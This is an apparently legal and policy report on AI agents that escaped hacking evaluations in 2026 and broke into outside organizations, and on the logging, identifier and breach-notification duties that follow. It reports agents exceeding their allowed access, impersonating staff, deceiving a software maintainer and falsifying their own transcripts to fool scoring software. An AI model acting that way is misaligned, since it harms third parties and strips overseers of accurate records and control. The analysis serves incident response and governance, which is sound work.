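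They propose a default retention period that a company can extend if an investigation requires it, with longer periods for riskier uses even before anything goes wrong. Their example of a default is the 30 days that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs in 2025. Cyber evaluations should qualify for a longer period.

Privacy is the main reason to delete customers' data quickly, and it matters less in a test with no customer. It matters again once an agent has broken into a real company, because the transcript may then contain stolen personal data and working passwords. The evaluator should restrict access to that transcript immediately. When the affected organization no longer needs the original data and passwords, the evaluator can replace them with hashes and keep the rest of the transcript.

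Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, focus on attacks against agents but suggest that their list of records could also help with incidents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They would add everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, messages between agents, and a record of who delegated each task. OpenAI's message board shows why the last two are useful. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Someone reading only one of those nine transcripts might not discover where the agent's instructions came from.

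Pustozerova and colleagues do not think a company should disclose everything it logs. Detailed reports can expose trade secrets and personal data, and an attacker might provoke an incident to force a competitor to publish this information. The researchers therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it reports. They do not specify how much activity before and after an incident a company needs to log.

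Public incident databases show what outsiders miss without access to such records. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate reports and merged duplicates to produce 487 entries. Each entry has a permanent identifier, a source and a supporting quotation, and marks unknown details as unknown. The registry also distinguishes real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. But public sources contained too little information about agents' access privileges, or whether safeguards had worked, for the researchers to analyze either. A developer's own logs could often supply these details.

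Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the registry, because nobody knows how many agent runs took place without an incident. Real harm occurred in 81 of the 336 records (24 percent) in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, but this share depends heavily on who publishes, and rises to 40 percent without the ten largest sources. An evaluator that logs every run knows the total number of runs and can calculate a rate for its own tests, as Anthropic did.

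### Identifiers that outsiders can read

An affected organization could find the right company much faster if an agent's traffic identified its operator. Search engines' web crawlers have long given their names in requests. An agent's requests could also carry the operator's name, a contact address and a code for the run. In the invented case, Northwick would then have found the code CY-0512-0387 in its web log and could have sent it straight to the evaluator.

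Pustozerova and colleagues propose something similar for an operator's internal records. They want the records to link each tool call to the identity the agent was using and show whether it was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity. A public identifier would give some of that information to the organization receiving the request.

A name in a request is easy to spoof, since anyone can copy it. The agent at AISI invented several identities, and the agents that probed Epoch AI's website impersonated its staff. A digital signature would let the recipient check that a request came from the named operator. The signing key would have to stay in the equipment at the edge of the network, because an agent that obtained it could sign any request.

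Privacy is a more serious objection for agents that work for customers. A permanent identifier would let websites track one person's agent across the internet. A new code for each session would reduce this risk, because only the operator could link the codes. In a test there is usually no customer to protect, but a developer may want to hide that it is testing an unreleased model. The code doesn't need to include the model's name, although the volume of signed traffic might still hint at the test.

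The biggest limitation is that many agents would not carry an identifier. Criminals running their own models have no reason to add one, and an intermediary may remove it. Equipment that labels traffic on an approved route also would not help if an agent found another way out. In Irregular's tests, neither company knew the connection was open, so they would have had no reason to label traffic there. Identifiers would probably be most useful in tests like AISI's, where the evaluator intends the agent to use the internet and controls the route.

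A request without an identifier should not count as evidence that no developer was involved. At Hugging Face, the useful clue was the name of OpenAI's package server, which ended up in the victim's evidence by accident.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most specific logging rules, but they apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and safety components of some regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the companies that provide the systems and the organizations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

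These duties are not yet in force. Pustozerova and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the duties until December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and until August 2, 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Even then, they probably won't cover the kind of tests that led to the 2026 break-ins. Testing a general-purpose model's hacking skills doesn't by itself make the model a high-risk system, and Article 2(8) excludes most research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that accidentally gets out of its test environment doesn't fit that description well.

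The rules would also be too weak for this purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, and that six months may pass before anyone recognizes a gradual compromise. Logs kept for six months would also have expired before Anthropic found its January incident.

European data protection law, however, requires organizations to limit the personal data they collect and keep. The law doesn't rule out keeping logs for a year, but an evaluator subject to it needs a specific reason and a fixed retention period. A documented delay of more than six months in finding a break-in is a much stronger justification than the possibility that the logs might be needed someday.

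The US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) specifically for training and testing advanced agents. Its ten voluntary practices include collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence and, separately, securing the monitors.

The companies' own commitments also leave log retention open. Anthropic's August 31 requirements for outside evaluators cover isolation and monitoring but don't set a retention period. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practices, but it doesn't appear to have been published yet. Irregular also says companies should agree in advance on how to share transcripts and other evidence. A developer and an evaluator could sensibly do this in their contract, specifying which of them keeps the outbound traffic log, for how long, and how quickly the other can get a copy after an alarm.

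## Who must notify under data-breach and cybersecurity laws

A developer that learns from its own transcripts that its agent broke into a company's systems may have no legal duty to tell the company. Data-breach and cybersecurity laws generally place the duty to notify on whoever holds the data or runs the system. In this case that is the company itself, which may not know about the break-in.

Lawyers who have written about the July incidents differ on how firmly the law places the duty to notify on the breached organization. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face case, concludes that breach notification works as it always has, with the victim as the regulated party. Zick's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026), written for the firm Foley Hoag, calls it "not yet clear" whether a company must notify when its AI causes a breach at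 another organization. The texts of the laws mostly support HSF Kramer, although a few provisions could apply to a developer.

### What each law requires

| Law | Who must notify | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | When the controller becomes aware | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority |
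| GDPR, Article 34 | The controller | A breach likely to put people at high risk | When the controller becomes aware | Without undue delay | The people concerned |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors | A significant incident | When the organization becomes aware | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team; sometimes customers |
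| California Civil Code 1798.82, data owners | A business that owns or licenses the data | An unauthorized person has probably acquired certain unencrypted personal information | Discovery, or notification by someone else | 30 calendar days | Affected California residents; also the state attorney general if there are more than 500 |
| The same section, other holders | A business that maintains data it does not own | The same | Discovery | Immediately | The data's owner or licensee |
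| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the US | A material cybersecurity incident | When the company decides that it is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Covered critical infrastructure organizations | A qualifying cyber incident | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK has a nearly identical version. Its definition of a breach covers both accidental and unlawful access, so it makes no difference whether the attacker was a person, as HSF Kramer points out. The controller, the party that decides why and how the data are used, must notify the authority. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay.

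Under Guidelines 9/2022 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a controller is "aware" of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a vague warning, the controller may investigate briefly before the clock starts. But if a third party provides clear evidence that it has received the controller's data, the board considers the controller aware at once. The 72 hours therefore start when a developer calls with an excerpt from the transcript.

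A company that never notices an intrusion doesn't miss this deadline, but it may still have broken Article 32, which requires appropriate security. HSF Kramer expects victims to face the usual scrutiny of their defenses whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. A victim that learns of an intrusion from a developer may therefore have to answer a regulator's questions about its security as well as report the breach within three days.

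NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, health and digital services, and applies whether or not an incident involves personal data. An incident can be significant, and therefore reportable, because it disrupts the organization's own services or because it could do considerable damage to others. A developer covered by NIS2 might therefore have to report an incident like OpenAI's, in which agents first took over the developer's own package server. The case for reporting is much weaker for the tests Irregular built, where the agents left through a connection that was already open. In either case, the report would go to the authorities, and the directive's provision on informing others concerns an organization's own customers.

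The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information on them. Google's parent company and Meta are both publicly listed, but the SEC's incident disclosure rule, Item 1.05, probably wouldn't apply to their agents' break-ins, even if they were large enough to matter to investors. Although the break-ins were arguably conducted through the companies' systems, breaking into somebody else's database doesn't by itself jeopardize the developer's own systems or data.

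California passed the first US breach notification law in 2002, and every other state now has one. Deadlines and definitions vary, but most of these laws make a similar distinction between a business that owns data and one that maintains it for someone else. California's 30-day limit took effect in January 2026, and a business can take longer if the police request a delay or if it needs the time to determine the scope of the breach and secure its systems.

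The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but companies have no duty under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the final text isn't public, so companies can't yet tell how much CISA has changed its 2024 proposal, including which organizations it covers.

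The act excludes incidents caused in good faith at the request of the system's owner, which exempts ordinary security testing. A company that an agent reached by accident made no such request, so it would still have to report the incident if the rule covered the company. The agent's developer would not have to report, because the duty falls on the organization that experiences the incident.

### One break-in under every law

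Suppose an agent opens the production database of Calder Fittings, an invented company, on May 1 and copies 400 customer records. Calder doesn't notice. The agent's developer finds the transcript, which still contains the records, on Friday, July 24. It calls Calder at 10 a.m. on Monday, July 27 and sends an excerpt as proof. So that all the laws are relevant, assume Calder has customers in Europe and California, is listed in New York, and belongs to a sector that both NIS2 and CIRCIA cover.

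| Law | What Calder has to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Notify the data protection authority, unless a risk to customers is unlikely | 10 a.m. on July 30 |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Tell European customers, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| NIS2 | Send a warning, a notification and a final report, if the incident is significant | July 28, July 30 and about August 30 |
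| California | Write to affected residents, if the records include the kinds of information the statute lists | August 26 |
| SEC | File a public notice, if the incident is material | August 7, if Calder decides this on August 3 |
| CIRCIA | Nothing yet; a report to CISA if the rule were in force and the incident qualified | July 30 |

No deadline ran during the 87 days before the call. If the developer had waited until September to call, Calder's deadlines would have started then, and the developer wouldn't have missed any deadline of its own under these provisions. If the developer had never called, Calder might never have had to notify anyone.

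The duties also depend on what the 400 records contain. If they are stock levels, the GDPR and the California statute don't apply, but NIS2, the SEC rule and CIRCIA still can, because they don't depend on personal data. If they are names, delivery addresses and past orders, the GDPR applies, since it covers any information about an identifiable person. California's statute doesn't, because it covers only a name combined with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number or medical information, or a login with its password. Calder could then have three days to notify a European authority and no duty to notify its customers in California. Even if California's statute did cover the records, 400 residents would be too few to require a notice to the state's attorney general.

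Calder's location matters less than where its customers are. California's law protects California residents and applies to any company that does business in the state, so a firm in Munich may have to comply. The GDPR can also apply to a California company that offers goods to people in Europe. A California company with only local customers would have no duties under the GDPR or NIS2.

If Calder were private, it would have no duty under Item 1.05. If it were listed, it probably still wouldn't have one, because a reasonable investor is unlikely to care about 400 delivery addresses. At a small drug company, though, 400 rows of unpublished trial results might well be material.

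Many of the organizations that agents reach by accident probably have few or no notification duties. A small private business in California that loses ordinary contact details may not have to notify anybody, even after the developer tells it about the break-in. Its customers would then hear about the break-in only if the business chose to tell them.

#### Facts that only the developer has

To decide whether the GDPR requires a notice, Calder must judge the risk to its customers, but the developer has most of the relevant facts. The board's guidelines let a company consider that data reached a trusted recipient, such as a regular supplier that received a file by mistake and can be relied on to delete it. The developer might argue that it qualifies because the records never left its transcripts. Calder shouldn't accept this without asking who has read the transcripts, whether the agent sent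 copies elsewhere, and whether anyone else could have used the same weakness between May and July. Calder also has no existing relationship with the developer that would justify that trust.

The problem is worse when nobody has identified the attacker. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify while the facts needed to classify the incident are outside its control. If Hugging Face had become aware of a notifiable breach on July 13, its 72-hour notification deadline would have fallen on July 16, four days before the match with OpenAI's evidence. On July 16 it would still have had to treat the attacker as a possible criminal.

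The GDPR reduces this difficulty by letting a company report in stages. Calder can report on July 30 that somebody copied 400 records during an AI test, and add the developer's answers later, but what it can add depends on the developer's cooperation. Lowenstein Sandler warns that this imbalance can also hurt an organization in later proceedings, where it may have the burden of proving what happened.

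### Proposed changes to the GDPR deadline

The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to the authorities from 72 hours to 96. The proposal would also require organizations to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, the threshold that already applies to telling the people concerned. Neither change was law as of August, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), by the compliance company Bright Defense. Both changes are part of the Digital Omnibus but separate from its AI amendments, on which EU negotiators reached a deal in May.

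The member states agreed on their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They too want longer deadlines and a different rule on which breaches to report (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), but no obligation has changed yet. They rejected a single EU portal for reports in favor of one entry point in each country (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

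Negotiations between the two institutions can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. A split in the largest political group, the EPP, has stalled Parliament's work, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December notice from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, companies should plan for a 72-hour notification deadline.

Hickman, quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make almost no practical difference for most companies, because a first report has to be brief and the details follow later. In the example, Calder's deadline would move from Thursday morning to Friday morning.

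Raising the threshold would matter more. A leak of names and delivery addresses may create some risk but not a high one, and Calder would then no longer have to report it to the authority. Regulators would hear less about minor break-ins by agents, including any that shared a cause with more serious ones.

### The developer as controller of the copied records

The developer still has 400 people's details in its transcripts. If this makes it a controller under the GDPR, it has its own duties to those people, whatever Calder does. HSF Kramer's analysis doesn't address this question, and no court appears to have ruled on it for data that an AI agent took during a test.

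The main argument for controller status is that the GDPR counts storage as processing and treats as the controller whoever in fact decides its purpose and means. The developer, perhaps with the evaluator, decided to record everything its agents did and to keep the transcripts for scoring and research. It can be a controller without having known whose details the transcripts would contain. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google was a controller of personal data on the pages its search engine indexed, even though the engine collected pages automatically and didn't single out personal data. The agent isn't a legal person and can't be a controller, so if the developer and evaluator aren't responsible for the copies, nobody is.

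On the other hand, the developer never chose to collect these people's data. Unlike Google, which set out to index the web, the developer meant its agent to attack a simulation with no real people in it. It would also be odd to treat every accidental holder as a controller. Someone who received a misdirected spreadsheet would immediately take on most of the sending company's duties, although under the board's guidelines such a recipient should simply return or delete the file.

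The case that the developer is a controller becomes much stronger once it finds the records. On July 24 it has to decide whether to delete them, seal them or keep using them, and each is a decision about why and how to process personal data. Before that date its status is arguable, although a court that followed *Google Spain* closely might well find that the developer had been a controller since May.

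#### What controller status would require

Even as a controller, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the original break-in under Article 33, because the intruder breached the security of Calder's database and the developer wasn't the controller of that database. The developer would have to report a second breach, for example if somebody stole the transcripts.

Article 14 is more promising for the people affected. It requires a controller that obtained personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to tell that person what it holds, why, and where the data came from, normally within a month. If the month began on July 24, Calder's customers could expect a notice from the developer by August 24. The notice would have to identify Calder as the source, and it might reach customers before anything from Calder does.

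The developer doesn't have to contact people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but this is hard to argue for 400 people whose addresses are in the file. If the records contained only account numbers, the developer might have no way to contact anyone except through Calder. In both cases, the practical solution is for the developer to call Calder first and agree on who will write to the customers.

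The developer would also need a legal basis for keeping the records. The best one is probably a legitimate interest in investigating, since Calder may need the copies to learn what the agent took. That interest wouldn't justify leaving the records in transcripts that researchers use for other work. Giving the transcripts to an outside investigator, such as METR, would disclose the data again, so the developer should first remove any personal details the investigator doesn't need.

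The penalties give a developer good reason to dispute that it is a controller. Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic principles can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation. But the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A developer that sealed the records and called Calder within days would have a reasonable defense for its conduct after the discovery, though perhaps not for leaving the test connected to the internet.

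The GDPR might also not apply to an American developer at all. It covers processing connected with the activities of an office in the EU, as well as companies abroad that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behavior. Most large developers sell to Europeans and have European offices, but a hacking test run in California isn't obviously part of that business. The law would be more likely to apply if staff in Europe had helped run the test. A British evaluator such as AISI would be subject to the UK version.

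If a developer and an evaluator share the decisions about a test, they may be joint controllers, and the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on how to divide their responsibilities. If one only stores transcripts on the other's instructions, they may instead be controller and processor. Their contract is evidence of the relationship, but a regulator would look at who actually made the decisions.

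#### The same question in California

California's rule for businesses that maintain data they don't own comes closest to requiring the call to Calder. Read literally, it might cover the developer, which has a file of personal information that belongs to Calder. If it applied, the developer would have to tell Calder "immediately" after discovering the breach, and three days might be too long.

A serious difficulty with this argument is that the statute defines a breach as unauthorized acquisition that compromises personal information "maintained by the person or business". Calder, not the developer, maintained the records when the agent copied them. Legislators were evidently thinking of companies such as payroll services, which hold data with the owner's permission. A court would probably reject the argument, but a developer that relied on that outcome would be taking a legal risk when notifying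 would take only a phone call. The rule also covers only the sensitive kinds of information the statute lists.

### Contract, negligence and consumer law

AI safety laws impose separate reporting duties on developers, but Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face incident. If so, any duty to report it would have to come from more general law.

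#### Contract

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the law firm Saul Ewing, recommends that companies buying AI tools require the seller to report a containment failure within 24 to 48 hours. It also advises agreeing in advance on who pays for investigation, repairs and notification if an agent harms an outside party. A developer and an evaluator could use similar terms, since either may see the evidence first.

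Contracts give the affected organization weak protection because it usually isn't a party to them. If Irregular promised to notify Anthropic within 48 hours and took 60, Anthropic would have a claim, but the company whose database was opened normally would not. California and English law both let an outsider enforce a promise that the parties intended to benefit that outsider. A clause requiring them to notify "any organization whose systems the agent reaches" would give the affected organization a decent argument, unless the contract also excluded third-party claims, as many do.

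Some affected organizations have a contract with the developer. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and when an agent opens an account on GitHub or PyPI, that platform's terms of use may apply. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach theirs, including when a vendor's own supplier is at fault. Few small businesses will have such an agreement with an AI developer.

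Contracts can also discourage disclosure. An evaluator may have promised to keep everything about an unreleased model confidential, including what the model did to a third party. The parties can avoid this conflict by agreeing, before the test begins, on an exception for warning affected organizations.

#### A duty to warn

US law generally doesn't require people to warn a stranger of danger unless they created it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, recognizes a duty of reasonable care when someone's earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, even if that conduct wasn't careless. A developer whose agent has taken a working password has created a continuing risk and can give a warning with little effort.

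The words "physical harm" are the obstacle for Calder, whose losses would be financial, such as investigators' fees and lost business. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost because of a gas leak, since they had suffered no injury or property damage. A hospital would have a stronger claim than Calder because a break-in there could endanger patients.

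Calder would also have to prove that the silence itself caused damage. If a criminal used the same password on July 26, a call on July 24 might have prevented the resulting loss, but not anything that happened in May or June, before the developer knew.

According to the published analyses, a claim for the original break-in is more likely to succeed. Zick considers negligence a better fit than computer-crime law, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters and ran the models in an environment that failed to contain them. HSF Kramer agrees that courts can apply the usual questions of duty, breach and causation, but notes that nobody has tested whether a company is automatically liable for its agent, as an employer can be for an employee.

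Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the ordinary limits on recovering financial losses apply.

#### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2022, FTC staff wrote that a breached company may violate this law by failing to disclose information that would help people protect themselves, even if no breach notification law applies. This was the staff's view, not a court ruling, and it concerned the company that suffered the breach.

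Extending it to a developer would take a further step, but the test for unfairness fits quite well. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Calder's customers can't avoid a harm they don't know about, and silence benefits nobody except the developer. It is harder to show that the injury is substantial, because 400 delivery addresses in a sealed transcript may injure no one. The theory would work better if the data were thousands of customers' working passwords.

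A deception claim is simpler if the developer has made a false statement. A developer that publicly denied any outside harm while its staff knew about Calder would face more legal risk than one that had said nothing.

### Computer-crime law and the risks of admission

A developer that calls Calder is admitting that its software broke into a computer, which is normally a crime when a person does it deliberately. Lawyers will probably want to review the call first, which takes time.

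The risk of prosecution appears low if nobody intended the break-in. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorization, and Zick notes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorized. Section 3 of that Act covers reckless damage and includes "causing an act to be done". HSF Kramer doubts that it would apply to the operator of an agent, because even a person who is reckless about an act's consequences must know that the act is unauthorized, and the operator here may not have known about the act at all.

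Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* likewise finds the act harder to apply if the fault was negligence or recklessness in designing or containing the system. It suggests Parliament may need to decide whether releasing such a system recklessly should be an offense. No court has ruled on how either country's law applies to an agent that attacks an outsider without its operator's knowledge.

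If the developer kept running the same exercise after finding that the target's name led to a real company, prosecutors could argue that it foresaw the next break-in and accepted it. An employee who tries the stolen password during the investigation to see whether it still works is deliberately entering Calder's system without permission. Staff should instead send Calder the account name and let Calder check.

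Civil claims probably worry developers more. The US act lets victims sue but bars suits over negligent software design, which would rule out one obvious claim against a developer. Negligence claims under state law remain possible. HSF Kramer observes that a victim may be able to recover damages from an identifiable operator when it couldn't from an anonymous attacker, and expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place. From the call, Calder learns whom it could sue and that such a record exists.

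It is hard to tell how much this deterred anyone in 2026, because organizations that kept quiet wouldn't appear among the known cases. The companies have said little about their legal exposure. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether victims were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had been in touch, and none of them answered.

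A developer that stays silent also faces legal risks, which grow with time. Any continuing damage increases the potential claim, and a delay is hard to explain to a jury. Waiting may not prevent a lawsuit either, because the two-year limit for civil claims under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can run from the day the victim discovers the damage.

Concealing an incident carries far more legal risk than staying silent about it. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony after he hid a 2016 breach by human hackers. A developer that deletes transcripts to prevent an investigation could be in a similar position, unlike one that merely says nothing.

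Some laws already reduce the legal risk of admitting an incident. NIS2 provides that notifying the authorities doesn't by itself increase an organization's liability, and CIRCIA restricts the use in court of the reports it requires. These protections were written for reports to government bodies, not for a developer's call to the company its agent broke into, so anything the developer tells that company may later become evidence against it.

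## Who must report under AI safety laws

AI safety laws require the company that trained the model to report incidents, which data-breach laws mostly do not. The company must report to a government office, not to the organization the agent broke into. The American laws also set the reporting threshold so high that none of the known incidents clearly reached it.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
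|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
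| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its reporting duty covers any company that has trained a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

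1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Losing control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

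A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a person did it. An agent that escapes a test and hacks a company easily meets the conduct part of the definition, so the 2026 incidents lack only the scale of harm.

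The law, SB 53, was a compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than the earlier bill.

A report under SB 53 has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to name the affected organization. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't provide for sharing them with the victim, who can't get them through a public-records request either. An organization that suspects an AI agent broke into its systems can file its own report, since the state's reporting system is open to the public. The Office of Emergency Services has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review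 those from the public.

The 24-hour rule has a gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the first three kinds of incident require that someone has already been hurt or that the catastrophe has already happened. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has taken over a hospital's medication system, but no patient has been harmed yet. Read literally, SB 53 doesn't require a report unless the agent also deceived the developer. It would require one if a single patient were injured, because the third kind of incident has no minimum number of victims.

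### The 2026 cases under SB 53

The Hugging Face intrusion, the malicious PyPI package and AISI's case don't fall under the first three kinds, because nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of them and the damage was far below $1 billion. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, the package ran on 15 systems, and the maintainer in AISI's case rejected the agent's code. Only the fourth kind could apply, and it has several elements.

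| Element | Hugging Face | PyPI package | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | Arguably met: agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | Probably not: the package deceived outsiders, and the agent hid nothing from Anthropic | Probably not: the agent deceived a maintainer and the public |
| Aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring | Arguable: the agents wanted to fool the software scoring them | No sign of this | Probably not: the controls were AISI's, not Anthropic's |
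| Outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena went through these elements for Hugging Face in July and found each one uncertain. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception became stronger in late August, when Wijk and colleagues reported the falsified transcripts. OpenAI says the tampering never reached its monitors, but that may not matter legally, since the statute concerns deception used "to subvert" monitoring and doesn't clearly require the deception to work.

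The last element is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries to be far from the mass casualties the law describes. A reasonable counterargument is that the agents showed they could do enormous damage when they gained administrative control of several server clusters at a platform many companies depend on. Accepting this argument would make most serious intrusions reportable, though, and a legislature that wanted that result would probably have written the other three kinds more broadly.

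SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym was designed to make models hack. If an agent in the same test had caused somebody's death, the exclusion would not have applied.

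California officials nevertheless decided that the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The California Assembly's briefing for that hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out the fourth kind, the only one that might have applied. The evidence of falsified transcripts also wasn't public yet. The office has since told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

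### New York's shorter deadline

New York nearly had a much broader law. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original RAISE Act required reports of events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. One of its examples was a model autonomously doing something a user hadn't requested. Several of the 2026 incidents might well have qualified.

Governor Kathy Hochul considered the bill too vague and negotiated changes, which she signed on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law. New York, California and Illinois, whose law is SB 315, now define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena.

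The main difference is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, lists it as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20. If the incident had qualified and both laws had been in force, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23 in New York and August 4 in California. It published its first account on July 21, before both deadlines. Anthropic found its first three incidents on July 24 and announced them on July 30. That announcement would have met California's deadline, but New York would have required a report by July 27. The deadlines matter more for companies that would rather not disclose incidents publicly.

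New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act. It could usefully clarify what counts as a deceptive technique or as increased catastrophic risk, but it presumably can't waive the requirement of death or injury for the kinds of incident where the statute imposes it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office running the scheme may also accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's.

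### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models on the market, to report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as a failure or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
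- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third result gives affected organizations the best argument. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copies a company's customer records may have caused a serious incident without hurting anyone. But the records must contain personal data, and someone must have breached a legal obligation. The second condition again raises the unresolved dispute over whether the developer is a controller of the data its agent took. The argument would be fairly weak for Hugging Face, where the only customer records the agents reached were technical data about searches.

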